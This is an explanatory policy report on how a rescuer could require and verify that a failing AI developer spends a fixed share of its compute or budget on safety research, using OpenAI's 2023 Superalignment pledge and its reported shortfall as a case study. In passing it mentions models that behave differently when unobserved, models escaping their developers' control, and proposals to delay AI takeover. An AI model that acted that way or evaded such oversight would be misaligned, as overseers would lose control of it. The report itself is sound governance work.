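# Verifying a Required Share of Compute or Spending for AI Safety Research

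## What a required safety share is and why a rescuer might ask for one

A required safety share is a rule that obliges an AI developer to devote a fixed fraction of its computing power or budget to safety research, meaning work intended to make AI models controllable, honest, understandable or hard to misuse. The base, or the total from which the fraction is calculated, could be all of the company's computing power ("compute"), only the compute used for research, or revenue. In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, volunteered 20 percent of its compute for safety research but did not deliver it. A government could require a share by law or make it a contractual condition of rescuing a developer that has run out of money.

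### Rescues and the bargaining power they bring

A rescue is emergency support for a company that can no longer pay its debts or borrow on ordinary terms. The rescuer is usually a government, but it can also be a large supplier or investor. The main American instruments are emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, direct injections of capital, and guarantees of a company's debt. The US government used all four in the 2008 financial crisis. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, listed them in a House resolution that opposes using any of them for insolvent AI companies. A guarantee is a promise to pay lenders if the company cannot, so it may cost the rescuer nothing at first, but a company that needs one will accept conditions to get it.

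A failing company accepts a rescuer's conditions because the alternative, which in the United States is bankruptcy, is worse. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) explains that under Chapter 11 a business restructures its debts while it keeps operating, and under Chapter 7 it generally sells its assets to repay creditors. Shareholders are last in line in both cases and often get nothing. Owners who would refuse a safety share in a good year may well accept one when the company is struggling to make payroll.

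The rescuer's bargaining power is greatest just before it hands over the money. Afterwards, the company can borrow elsewhere again, and the rescuer, with its own money at stake, has little wish to fine the company it has just saved. The company's lawyers can also interpret any vague terms in its favour. Paying in instalments makes the rescuer's power last longer but doesn't remove the problem.

The company also has some bargaining power. Casar argues in the resolution that the collapse of an AI bubble could do at least as much damage as the dot-com crash or the 2008 crisis. A government that believes this cannot easily refuse a rescue, and the company knows it. Emergency talks also tend to last only days, which favours terms drafted beforehand.

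### The bailout debate in 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have been rescued, and no known rescue proposal includes a safety share. Americans are still debating whether to allow rescues at all. Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, unveiled their resolution on 28 October. It is nonbinding and, as Luckey notes, would not change existing laws on federal assistance and bankruptcy. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats took the House, or sooner if a chance arose.

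The campaign group Revolving Door Project went further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urging Democrats to reject public funds for the industry in advance and under any circumstance. Bolt (2026) told Republicans to adopt the same position in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, a column on the conservative site Townhall. The People United, a political action committee, says in its letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* that OpenAI's finance chief has already publicly urged a federal "backstop" for the company's data center debt.

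Public help can also come through legislation that isn't presented as a rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argued that a bill on permits and affordability is full of giveaways to the AI sector. If they are right, AI companies could receive public help without accepting rescue conditions, because a subsidy in general legislation doesn't require any one company to sign an agreement. The government might also take shares in a company. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI* that the parties had not settled the details. By July, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, put the figure under discussion at 5 percent. That stake would be in a working company, and a 5 percent shareholder can ask for a safety share but would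 ordinarily lack the votes to insist on one.

If opponents of bailouts prevail, a failing developer goes to bankruptcy court, with no rescuer to set terms. Casar's resolution lists aims for such a bankruptcy, including competition, support for workers and consumers, and priority for pension funds, but safety research is not among them.

### Why a share appeals to a rescuer

A company short of cash has good reason to cut safety research, which brings in little revenue. An unconditional rescue would keep paying for capabilities research, which makes models able to do more or makes such progress faster or cheaper. Taxpayers would then fund some of the risk along with the company's survival. Casar makes a broader version of this point about 2008, arguing that propping up firms without reforming how they do business encourages them to take excessive risks.

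A rescuer might require a share rather than a fixed sum because spending in this industry changes so quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A requirement of $100 million a year would have been 23 percent of the 2023 figure, but only about 0.25 percent of spending at the late-2026 rate of close to $40 billion a year. A share grows with the company and also shrinks with it, which matters when the company is in trouble.

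A share is also attractive because it is a single number. It is easy to announce and remember, and it looks easy to check by dividing one total by another. Conditions on results, such as a ban on releasing a model until it passes certain tests, require technical judgements that a finance ministry is badly placed to make. The drawback is that a share measures only inputs, so a developer can spend every required dollar on safety research that finds nothing useful. Opponents of bailouts could also fairly object that a safety condition makes a bad rescue easier to win support for.

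### Where the compute and money go

A frontier developer, one that builds the most capable models, uses compute mainly for R&D and external inference. R&D compute goes into making models, while external inference runs finished models for customers, such as when a chatbot answers a user's question. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025 and used a higher share for R&D in 2024.

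Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same work as a given set of chips. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million; for Anthropic it is 1.19 million. One percent of OpenAI's capacity would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents. These are outside estimates. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the OpenAI figure starts from the electrical power the company disclosed and infers the chips from Nvidia's sales. A second method, based on reported cloud spending, gave 1.64 million, which supports the total, but neither method shows what any particular chip was doing.

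Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs that produced released models took about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that models write), basic research and other development work. They estimate shares of 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, though with wide error bars. Most R&D compute is therefore spread over many jobs, including safety experiments.

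Developers also run models for their own staff, and this use is growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. This use belongs with R&D compute because its purpose is research, even though the chips are doing inference. Safeguard compute, a separate category, runs the monitors and misuse filters that watch deployed models. A developer needs it to operate safely, but it is an operating cost and produces no research.

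Money covers all of this and staff as well. Epoch AI has broken down spending at the three developers for which it found enough data, in millions of US dollars, with each item's share of total spending in brackets:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
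| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market prospectuses. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI considers them somewhat speculative. All three companies spent far more than they earned, which is normal for young firms in a growing industry but leaves them dependent on investors and lenders. None of the breakdowns lists safety research separately, so an outsider can use figures like these to estimate the total against which a safety share would be measured, but not the amount spent on safety.

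### Safety research, capabilities research and work that is both

A team that tests whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching, and looks for ways to detect the difference, is doing safety research by almost any definition. Finding a way to train the same model in half the time is capabilities research. AI systems now do some capabilities research themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in a 2026 report on automated AI research that Anthropic's models significantly outperform people on a task of speeding up model training within a fixed time budget.

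In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce something harmful, but it also makes it better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A company that had to fill a safety quota could honestly count all of this work as safety research, and a sceptic could just as honestly refuse to count any of it.

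Automation adds to the difficulty, but it also strengthens the case for measuring compute as well as salaries. In one project that IFP describes, Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers a similar amount of time, five to seven days, to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Where results like that hold, the amount of safety research a company can do depends heavily on how many chips its safety researchers may use. But a system that can propose and test hypotheses about safety can probably do the same for capabilities, so it isn't obvious whether the cost of building it should count as safety spending.

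### Resource duties in existing rules

The existing rule closest to a safety share is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control.

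Under Measure 8.2 of that chapter, signatories commit to having their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the final text). These resources include staff, money, computational resources, and access to information and knowledge, and they must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The measure doesn't specify an amount, or a total from which a share could be calculated. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so each company initially judges how much to allocate.

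The measure also has a different purpose from a safety share. It provides resources for the people who oversee, manage, monitor and check the risks of the company's own models. A signatory could give all of them ample resources and still do no research on how to control models built five years from now. A rescuer could borrow the Code's list of resources, but would have to add a required amount and a research purpose.

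California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Kodama and Chen point out that its commitments then bind the company, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that wrote a safety share into its framework would presumably have to honour it. But the fine would be small compared with the money at stake, since one percent of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025 was $41 million.

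Among recent American proposals, the one in IFP's report is the closest to a safety share. IFP suggests that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, policymakers should encourage companies to move compute and talent out of the riskiest activities. Companies could move these resources to safety research, society's defences against AI misuse, or serving more customers. IFP doesn't specify a fraction, and it lists as an open question whether the US government should try to influence the allocation at all.

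A rescuer that wants a fixed share has to go further than any of these texts, which involves four tasks. First, the drafter must define the share by choosing a base and saying what counts as safety research. The base makes a large difference: ten percent of Anthropic's total spending in 2025 would have been $970 million, while ten percent of its R&D compute spending would have been $410 million. Second, the company must set the money or machines apart so that they aren't diverted to meet the deadline for the next model. Third, it must measure what they were used for, job by job, in units that make different chips comparable. Finally, an outside auditor must test the company's report against its records, and the rescuer must decide whether the company has met the condition.

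## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the terms it left open

When OpenAI promised a fixed share of its compute to safety in 2023, it named a base for that share, which was part of the first of these four tasks. As far as outsiders can tell, it did none of the other three. The promise was voluntary, so nobody could enforce it. It is still the best-known attempt by a frontier developer to make such a commitment, and most of what went wrong goes back to terms that OpenAI never settled.

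### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post announcing a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to make "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intent. It needed a great deal of compute because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at very large scale.

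OpenAI's post worded the pledge in two ways. Near the top, directly after announcing the team, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. The second version adds a time period and commits the compute to the problem, not specifically to the team. OpenAI then called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Both versions refer to compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI did not say how many chips that included.

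Leike filled some of the gaps in interviews that summer. He told Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the four years would end in mid-2027 and that the compute would go to his team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". In August he told Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the 20 percent applied to all the compute OpenAI then had access to plus everything it had ordered. He said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at scaling methods up might then use much of the compute on it.

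Wiblin passed on a listener's worry that 20 percent of the compute secured so far might turn out to be small compared with the company's future total. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would more than triple. He was also confident that the team would get even more compute if it had a good plan. He didn't say how much compute the team would receive each year.

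Most people remembered the pledge as larger than it was. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", leaving out the words "to date". Wiblin's introduction to the interview also says that OpenAI is devoting 20 percent of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include every chip the company bought until 2027. Leike himself left out the qualifier when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which AIwire quoted in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI therefore got public credit for pledging a share of all its compute, although its written commitment covered only a share of what it had in July 2023.

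### The refused requests and the end of the team

The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation on 17 May. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike, who had run the work, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He didn't say how much compute the team lacked.

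Four days later, the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn's sources were about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. By their account, the team drew its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

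The team published some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas, and that the team never had a clear measure of what the 20 percent meant. It could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If the source is right, the team had no agreed figure to cite when its requests failed.

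Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments over chips, so access to compute seems to have depended on who was asking for it. Another source said the problems went back to the team's first days.

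Kahn's sources had worked on or near the losing side of an internal dispute, so their accounts warrant some caution. Some stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, and others because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it, though Altman said that it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. All the sources said that the team got far less than 20 percent, but Kahn does not estimate how much it did get.

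### OpenAI's own account

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research, a wording that also left out "to date" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps OpenAI would take to meet the commitment or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating.

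Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company, VentureBeat reported in August. He said OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He gave no figure for the compute used so far.

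OpenAI had a fair case on one point, that it hadn't promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. The original post anticipated work by many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin a year earlier that the compute wasn't reserved for his own team. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise to the Superalignment team has to rely on the first version of the wording and ignore the second.

The reply also replaced the alignment of superintelligence with AI safety in general, and four years with an unspecified number of years. In the 2023 post, OpenAI had described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product. Under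 the 2024 reading, all of that can count towards the 20 percent, so a company that already did enough of it could keep the promise without adding any compute.

### What came out in 2026

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Its passage on the pledge, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, gives the first figure for the shortfall. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew's summary of the investigation combined the two claims as 1 to 2 percent on the oldest hardware, but the claim about the hardware comes from one person. Some of the four may also have been among Kahn's six sources, so the two reports may draw on fewer than ten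 people.

The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better machines for work that made money, which the company disputes. According to the article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. On the record, he called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". The *New Yorker* estimated that the 20 percent was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, so OpenAI gained something from announcing it whether or not the team received the chips.

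A month later, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another cofounder, had brought against OpenAI went to trial. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described under oath the closing of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and said that OpenAI would find its mission difficult to achieve without that kind of work. Her testimony was about teams, not amounts of compute. (According to the report, she learned of both closures at the end of 2024, which doesn't fit Kahn's account from May of that year.) The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, and Musk said he would appeal. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit, so the verdict doesn't settle what became of the 20 percent.

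ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in a commercial database of company policies, records an OpenAI safety page as it stood on 12 May 2026. The page refers to a Superalignment team and to the company "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. If the record is accurate, OpenAI was still displaying the larger version of the promise two years after it disbanded the team.

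In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's estimate of the compute overhead from its new monitoring, which matches the percentage in the pledge. This compute is for safeguards rather than research, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has counted it towards the pledge. Under a promise to spend 20 percent on "AI safety", however, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI couldn't count it.

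### How much the wording left open

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 in all. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI. The table applies four readings of "20 percent" to this firm.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
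| 20% of the first year's compute, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first year's capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The highest total is 15 times the lowest. OpenAI's phrase "to date" rules out the last row, the one most readers had in mind, but fits any of the other three. Under Leike's definition of the base, if the firm had already ordered all the machines for its second year, the base would be 200 units and the smallest total would rise from 20 to 40.

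The gap comes mainly from growth in the firm's compute. If it stayed at 100 units a year, the first and last rows would give 20 and 80, only a fourfold difference. Real developers have grown much faster than the firm in the example, whose compute rises eightfold. Anthropic's spending on compute was running about 90 times higher in late 2026 than in 2023, although the later figure includes other infrastructure.

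The 1 to 2 percent that the *New Yorker* reported would be too little if the pledge were spread evenly across the years. The firm in the table would then owe 5 of its 100 units in the first year. Even if its compute doubled that year, 2 percent of the new total would be only 4 units. But under the schedule in the table's second row, 1 percent is exactly what the firm owes in the first year. The reported figure also leaves out any work on superintelligence by OpenAI groups outside the team.

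This makes it hard to say that OpenAI has broken its word. If the sources are right, the company defeated the purpose of the pledge by giving too little compute to the team it had set up to do the work. But the four years don't end until mid-2027. A firm like the one in the table could do nothing for three years and then deliver all 20 units in the fourth, using 2.5 percent of that year's compute, or about nine days of its total computing.

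### What a binding clause has to fix

A rescuer's lawyers could close most of these gaps in a page or two, starting with the base, the total to which the percentage applies. The next section discusses which total to choose. Whichever the rescuer chooses, the clause has to say whether that total is fixed on one date or grows with the company, and whether it includes machines on order. If the total is fixed, the company should write down the amount the percentage comes to when it signs, for example in H100-equivalent GPU-hours (H100-equivalents multiplied by hours of use). Nobody outside OpenAI knows what 20 percent of its compute in July 2023 came to, so outsiders can't work out how much it still owes.

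The period needs an end date and a minimum for each part. OpenAI already budgeted compute by the quarter, and a quarterly minimum would rule out the second row of the table. Some carry-over is reasonable because research doesn't use chips at a steady rate, but without a limit the company could put off most of the work until the last quarter, when the rescuer has little bargaining power left.

The clause must also say which team or purpose the compute is for. Compute promised to a named team is easy to check, but the company can dissolve the team, as OpenAI did with more than three years of the pledge left. A purpose such as "AI safety" still applies after any reorganisation, but it lets the company count work it was doing anyway. A drafter could combine the two by defining the purpose, naming the team that receives the compute first, and stating who receives it if that team closes.

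Chip quality matters because an hour on one chip can do more work than an hour on another. Converting hours into H100-equivalents accounts for differences in speed, but an old cluster may still have too little memory, or connections that are too slow, for experiments on the newest models, however many chips it has. The clause could require some of the compute to be on the same kind of machine the company uses to train its best model.

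Whether a safety team can use its compute allocation depends on its priority of access. The Superalignment team had a budget and could ask for more, but it competed with product teams for the extra capacity, and the executives who decided were also responsible for the products. One remedy is to reserve machines for safety work. At a minimum, the clause should say who can interrupt a safety job or refuse a request, and require a written reason that an auditor can read.

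Quarterly reporting could have revealed a summer 2023 shortfall that autumn. Instead, the public learned of it in May 2024, from people who risked losing their equity by talking. Each report should give both the compute allocated and the compute used, measured against the agreed base. The company should also have to release its staff from any agreement that stops them from speaking to the auditor.

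Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to declare a breach. Leike complained to Murati, who by Kahn's account helped decide on the requests. The senators could ask questions, but their letter didn't oblige OpenAI to give a number. When OpenAI said in 2024 that it was upholding the commitment, no outsider had both the records to check this and the authority to overrule it. The clause should name the person or body with that authority and set a deadline for the ruling. It should also set the penalty in advance, while the company still needs the money.

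## Choosing what to count, what to divide it by and how large a share to require

As OpenAI's pledge showed, a percentage promises nothing definite until the drafter has said what it is a percentage of. The duty is a fraction:

safety share = qualifying use / base

The safety share is the compute or money that goes to safety research (the qualifying use) divided by a base measured over the same period. The drafter has to choose the unit, the base, the period and the size of the required share, and decide whether to set a minimum for safety research or a maximum for capabilities research. The other choices can matter more than the size, because a company running the same jobs on the same machines can truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent or 11 percent, depending on how the share is defined.

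### One company's compute, divided several ways

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI developers to report regularly how they divided their compute and an outside auditor to check the report. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy for it. Their sample disclosure, which a company would compile from logs of its computing jobs, has these entries:

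| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic "trained on" | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

Non-capabilities R&D is research with minimal side benefits for capabilities, so it is the category closest to safety research. Safeguard classifiers check for misuse. Idle compute includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

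The 2 percent "trained on" entry covers customer traffic that later feeds back into training, and it is unclear whether the 19 percent for customers includes it. The caption in Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) says it does, but then the entries add up to only 98 percent, whereas they add up to 100 if the 2 percent is separate. The website's preview image supports the separate reading, since it gives capabilities R&D as 66 percent, or 64 plus 2. So customers account for 21 percent of the firm's compute, and Larsen and Dean treat 2 points of that as capabilities work.

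The firm's safety share depends on which entries go above and below the line:

| Qualifying use | Base | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4/100 | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Compute in use | 4/93 | 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D compute and "trained on" traffic | 4/70 | 5.7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D compute | 4/68 | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguards | All compute | 8/100 | 8% |
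| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguards | R&D compute and safeguards | 8/72 | 11% |

The "trained on" traffic hardly matters here, but it would matter more at a firm that trained on most of its customers' conversations. Safeguards make the largest difference, and a good reason to leave them out of qualifying use is that they grow with the customer business. Larsen and Dean's second sample disclosure describes a firm that has moved compute away from capabilities. Customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and safeguards rise with it from 4 to 11 percent. If safeguards counted, a company could move towards its target by selling more, without starting any new experiments.

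### Compute or money

The Superalignment team lacked compute, and a required share of compute would secure it directly. But that requirement wouldn't fund salaries, so a company could reserve thousands of chips for a safety team too small to use them. A required share of spending can cover staff, outside grants and equipment as well as chips, and the company's finance department already keeps the accounts.

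Spending is a flawed measure because it depends on prices as well as quantities. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports from Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November that the company's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for compute on short-term contracts. This compute cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. A company that charged its safety team for the more expensive compute could report higher safety spending without giving the team any more GPU-hours.

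Anthropic's accounts also show how much the choice of a money base matters, although its safety spending has to be estimated. The company estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives the other numbers, from Anthropic's October filing. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending over the first half of the year. That leaves about $4.1 billion a quarter for research, internal use and free users. If 6 percent of this went to safety, safety compute cost around $244 million a quarter.

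| Base, second quarter of 2026 | Amount ($ million) | $244 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 2.1% |
| Operating costs | 10,581 | 2.3% |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5,560 | 4.4% |
| Compute not used for paying customers | about 4,060 | 6% |

Operating costs are revenue minus the quarter's operating income of $974 million. R&D expense, a common line in company accounts, would probably fall between the last row and operating costs, because it includes researchers' pay as well as research compute but excludes the cost of serving customers. The same $244 million would then be between 2.3 and 6 percent of it. A drafter who includes researchers' pay in the base should also count safety researchers' pay as qualifying use, or the share will look smaller than it is.

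"Spending" needs a definition too. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. If a clause required 10 percent of "all expenses" to go to safety, that adjustment alone could raise the requirement by $9.4 billion, although none of it was spent on chips or staff. A clause based on spending should therefore refer to cash operating costs and list the exclusions.

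Compute is the better main measure for a rescuer that wants experiments to happen. A smaller spending requirement, covering only pay and outside grants, would keep chips from sitting idle for lack of people to use them.

### When the company grows or shrinks

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows, just as a fixed sum of money does. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's disclosure that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, so 20 percent of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity.

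If a company shrinks, a fixed amount can become impossible to deliver. A developer with 1.9 gigawatts that promised a fixed 0.38 gigawatts, or 20 percent, and then shrank to 0.6 gigawatts would owe 63 percent of what it had left. Whoever rescued the company would almost certainly waive the condition. Requiring only a share avoids this, but the safety programme then shrinks as the company sells machines. The clause can combine the two by requiring the share or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, with the minimum set well below the starting amount. For example, a firm with 1,000 units of compute might owe 15 percent, or 150 units, with a minimum of 60. The minimum would apply only if the firm fell below 400 units.

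Revenue is an awkward base for a company in distress because it can rise or fall quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from $1,382 million to $16,956 million in the year to September 2026, so a duty of 2.1 percent of revenue would have risen from $29 million to $356 million. In a collapse, revenue can fall long before a developer gives up its chips. AP reports that Anthropic has committed $895 billion to compute and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. A developer with similar contracts that lost half its customers would still have most of its chips, many of them idle. Safety experiments would cost least at that point, but a requirement based on revenue would shrink.

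The choice between all compute and R&D compute is closer. R&D compute tracks the activity that creates new risks, and it doesn't penalise a developer for serving more customers. If the firm in the sample disclosure doubled its total compute and used all the added compute to serve customers, a required 20 percent share of all compute would rise from 20 units to 40, even though its capabilities research hadn't grown.

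But a company can meet a required share of R&D compute by doing less R&D. Suppose the rescuer requires 20 percent from the same firm, which has 64 units in capabilities R&D and 4 in safety research. The firm could move 9.6 units from capabilities to safety, or move 12 from serving customers to safety. It could also move 48 units from capabilities to serving customers and leave safety research unchanged, since 4 is 20 percent of the remaining 20. A rescuer that mainly wants slower progress might be satisfied with that, but one that wants more safety research would have gained none. A failing company that cuts capabilities R&D to save money would also move closer to compliance.

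A share of all compute requires 20 units from that firm however it divides the rest. The total is also easier to check, because a company can't reduce it by describing R&D as customer service. For a rescue, the safer base is all compute under the company's control, including rented and idle machines. Because that base is larger, the percentage can be lower.

OpenAI's pledge lacked a quarterly minimum, which is useful even within a single year. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If a developer's compute grows at that rate, 39 percent of the year's total arrives in the last quarter. A firm required to give safety research 10 percent of its compute each year could give it none for nine months and still comply by giving it about a quarter for the final three. A quarterly minimum prevents this. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting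 every two weeks. That would be too short a period for testing compliance, since one big training run could push an honest company below its target, but such frequent reports would give the rescuer early warning.

Money fits a yearly test better because quarterly figures may be unaudited, as Anthropic's third-quarter figures are. A rescuer that wants to test both could check compute quarterly and money yearly.

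The company also has to know before the period ends how much it must devote to safety research. An estimate at the start of the quarter, with any shortfall carried into the next one, avoids the errors that come from using the previous period's base. Using that base is easier, but it makes the share too small when the company grows and too large when it shrinks. At the same doubling rate, 10 percent of last quarter's compute is only 7.1 percent of this quarter's, and 10 percent of last year's is 2.5 percent of this year's. For a firm that has just lost half its machines, 10 percent becomes 20.

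### A floor on safety research or a cap on capabilities research

A floor guarantees that some safety research takes place but doesn't limit anything else. If a developer with a 20 percent floor goes from 100 units of compute to 400, its safety research must reach 80 units, and its capabilities research can quadruple too. A cap limits capabilities research but lets the developer choose how to use the freed compute.

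Larsen and Dean propose a cap on capabilities R&D. They roughly estimate that limiting it to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider a year most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to build a more durable system. In their second sample disclosure, capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, counting traffic used for training. Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguards and 7 to non-capabilities R&D. Safety research therefore gets only about 15 percent of the freed compute, even in their own example.

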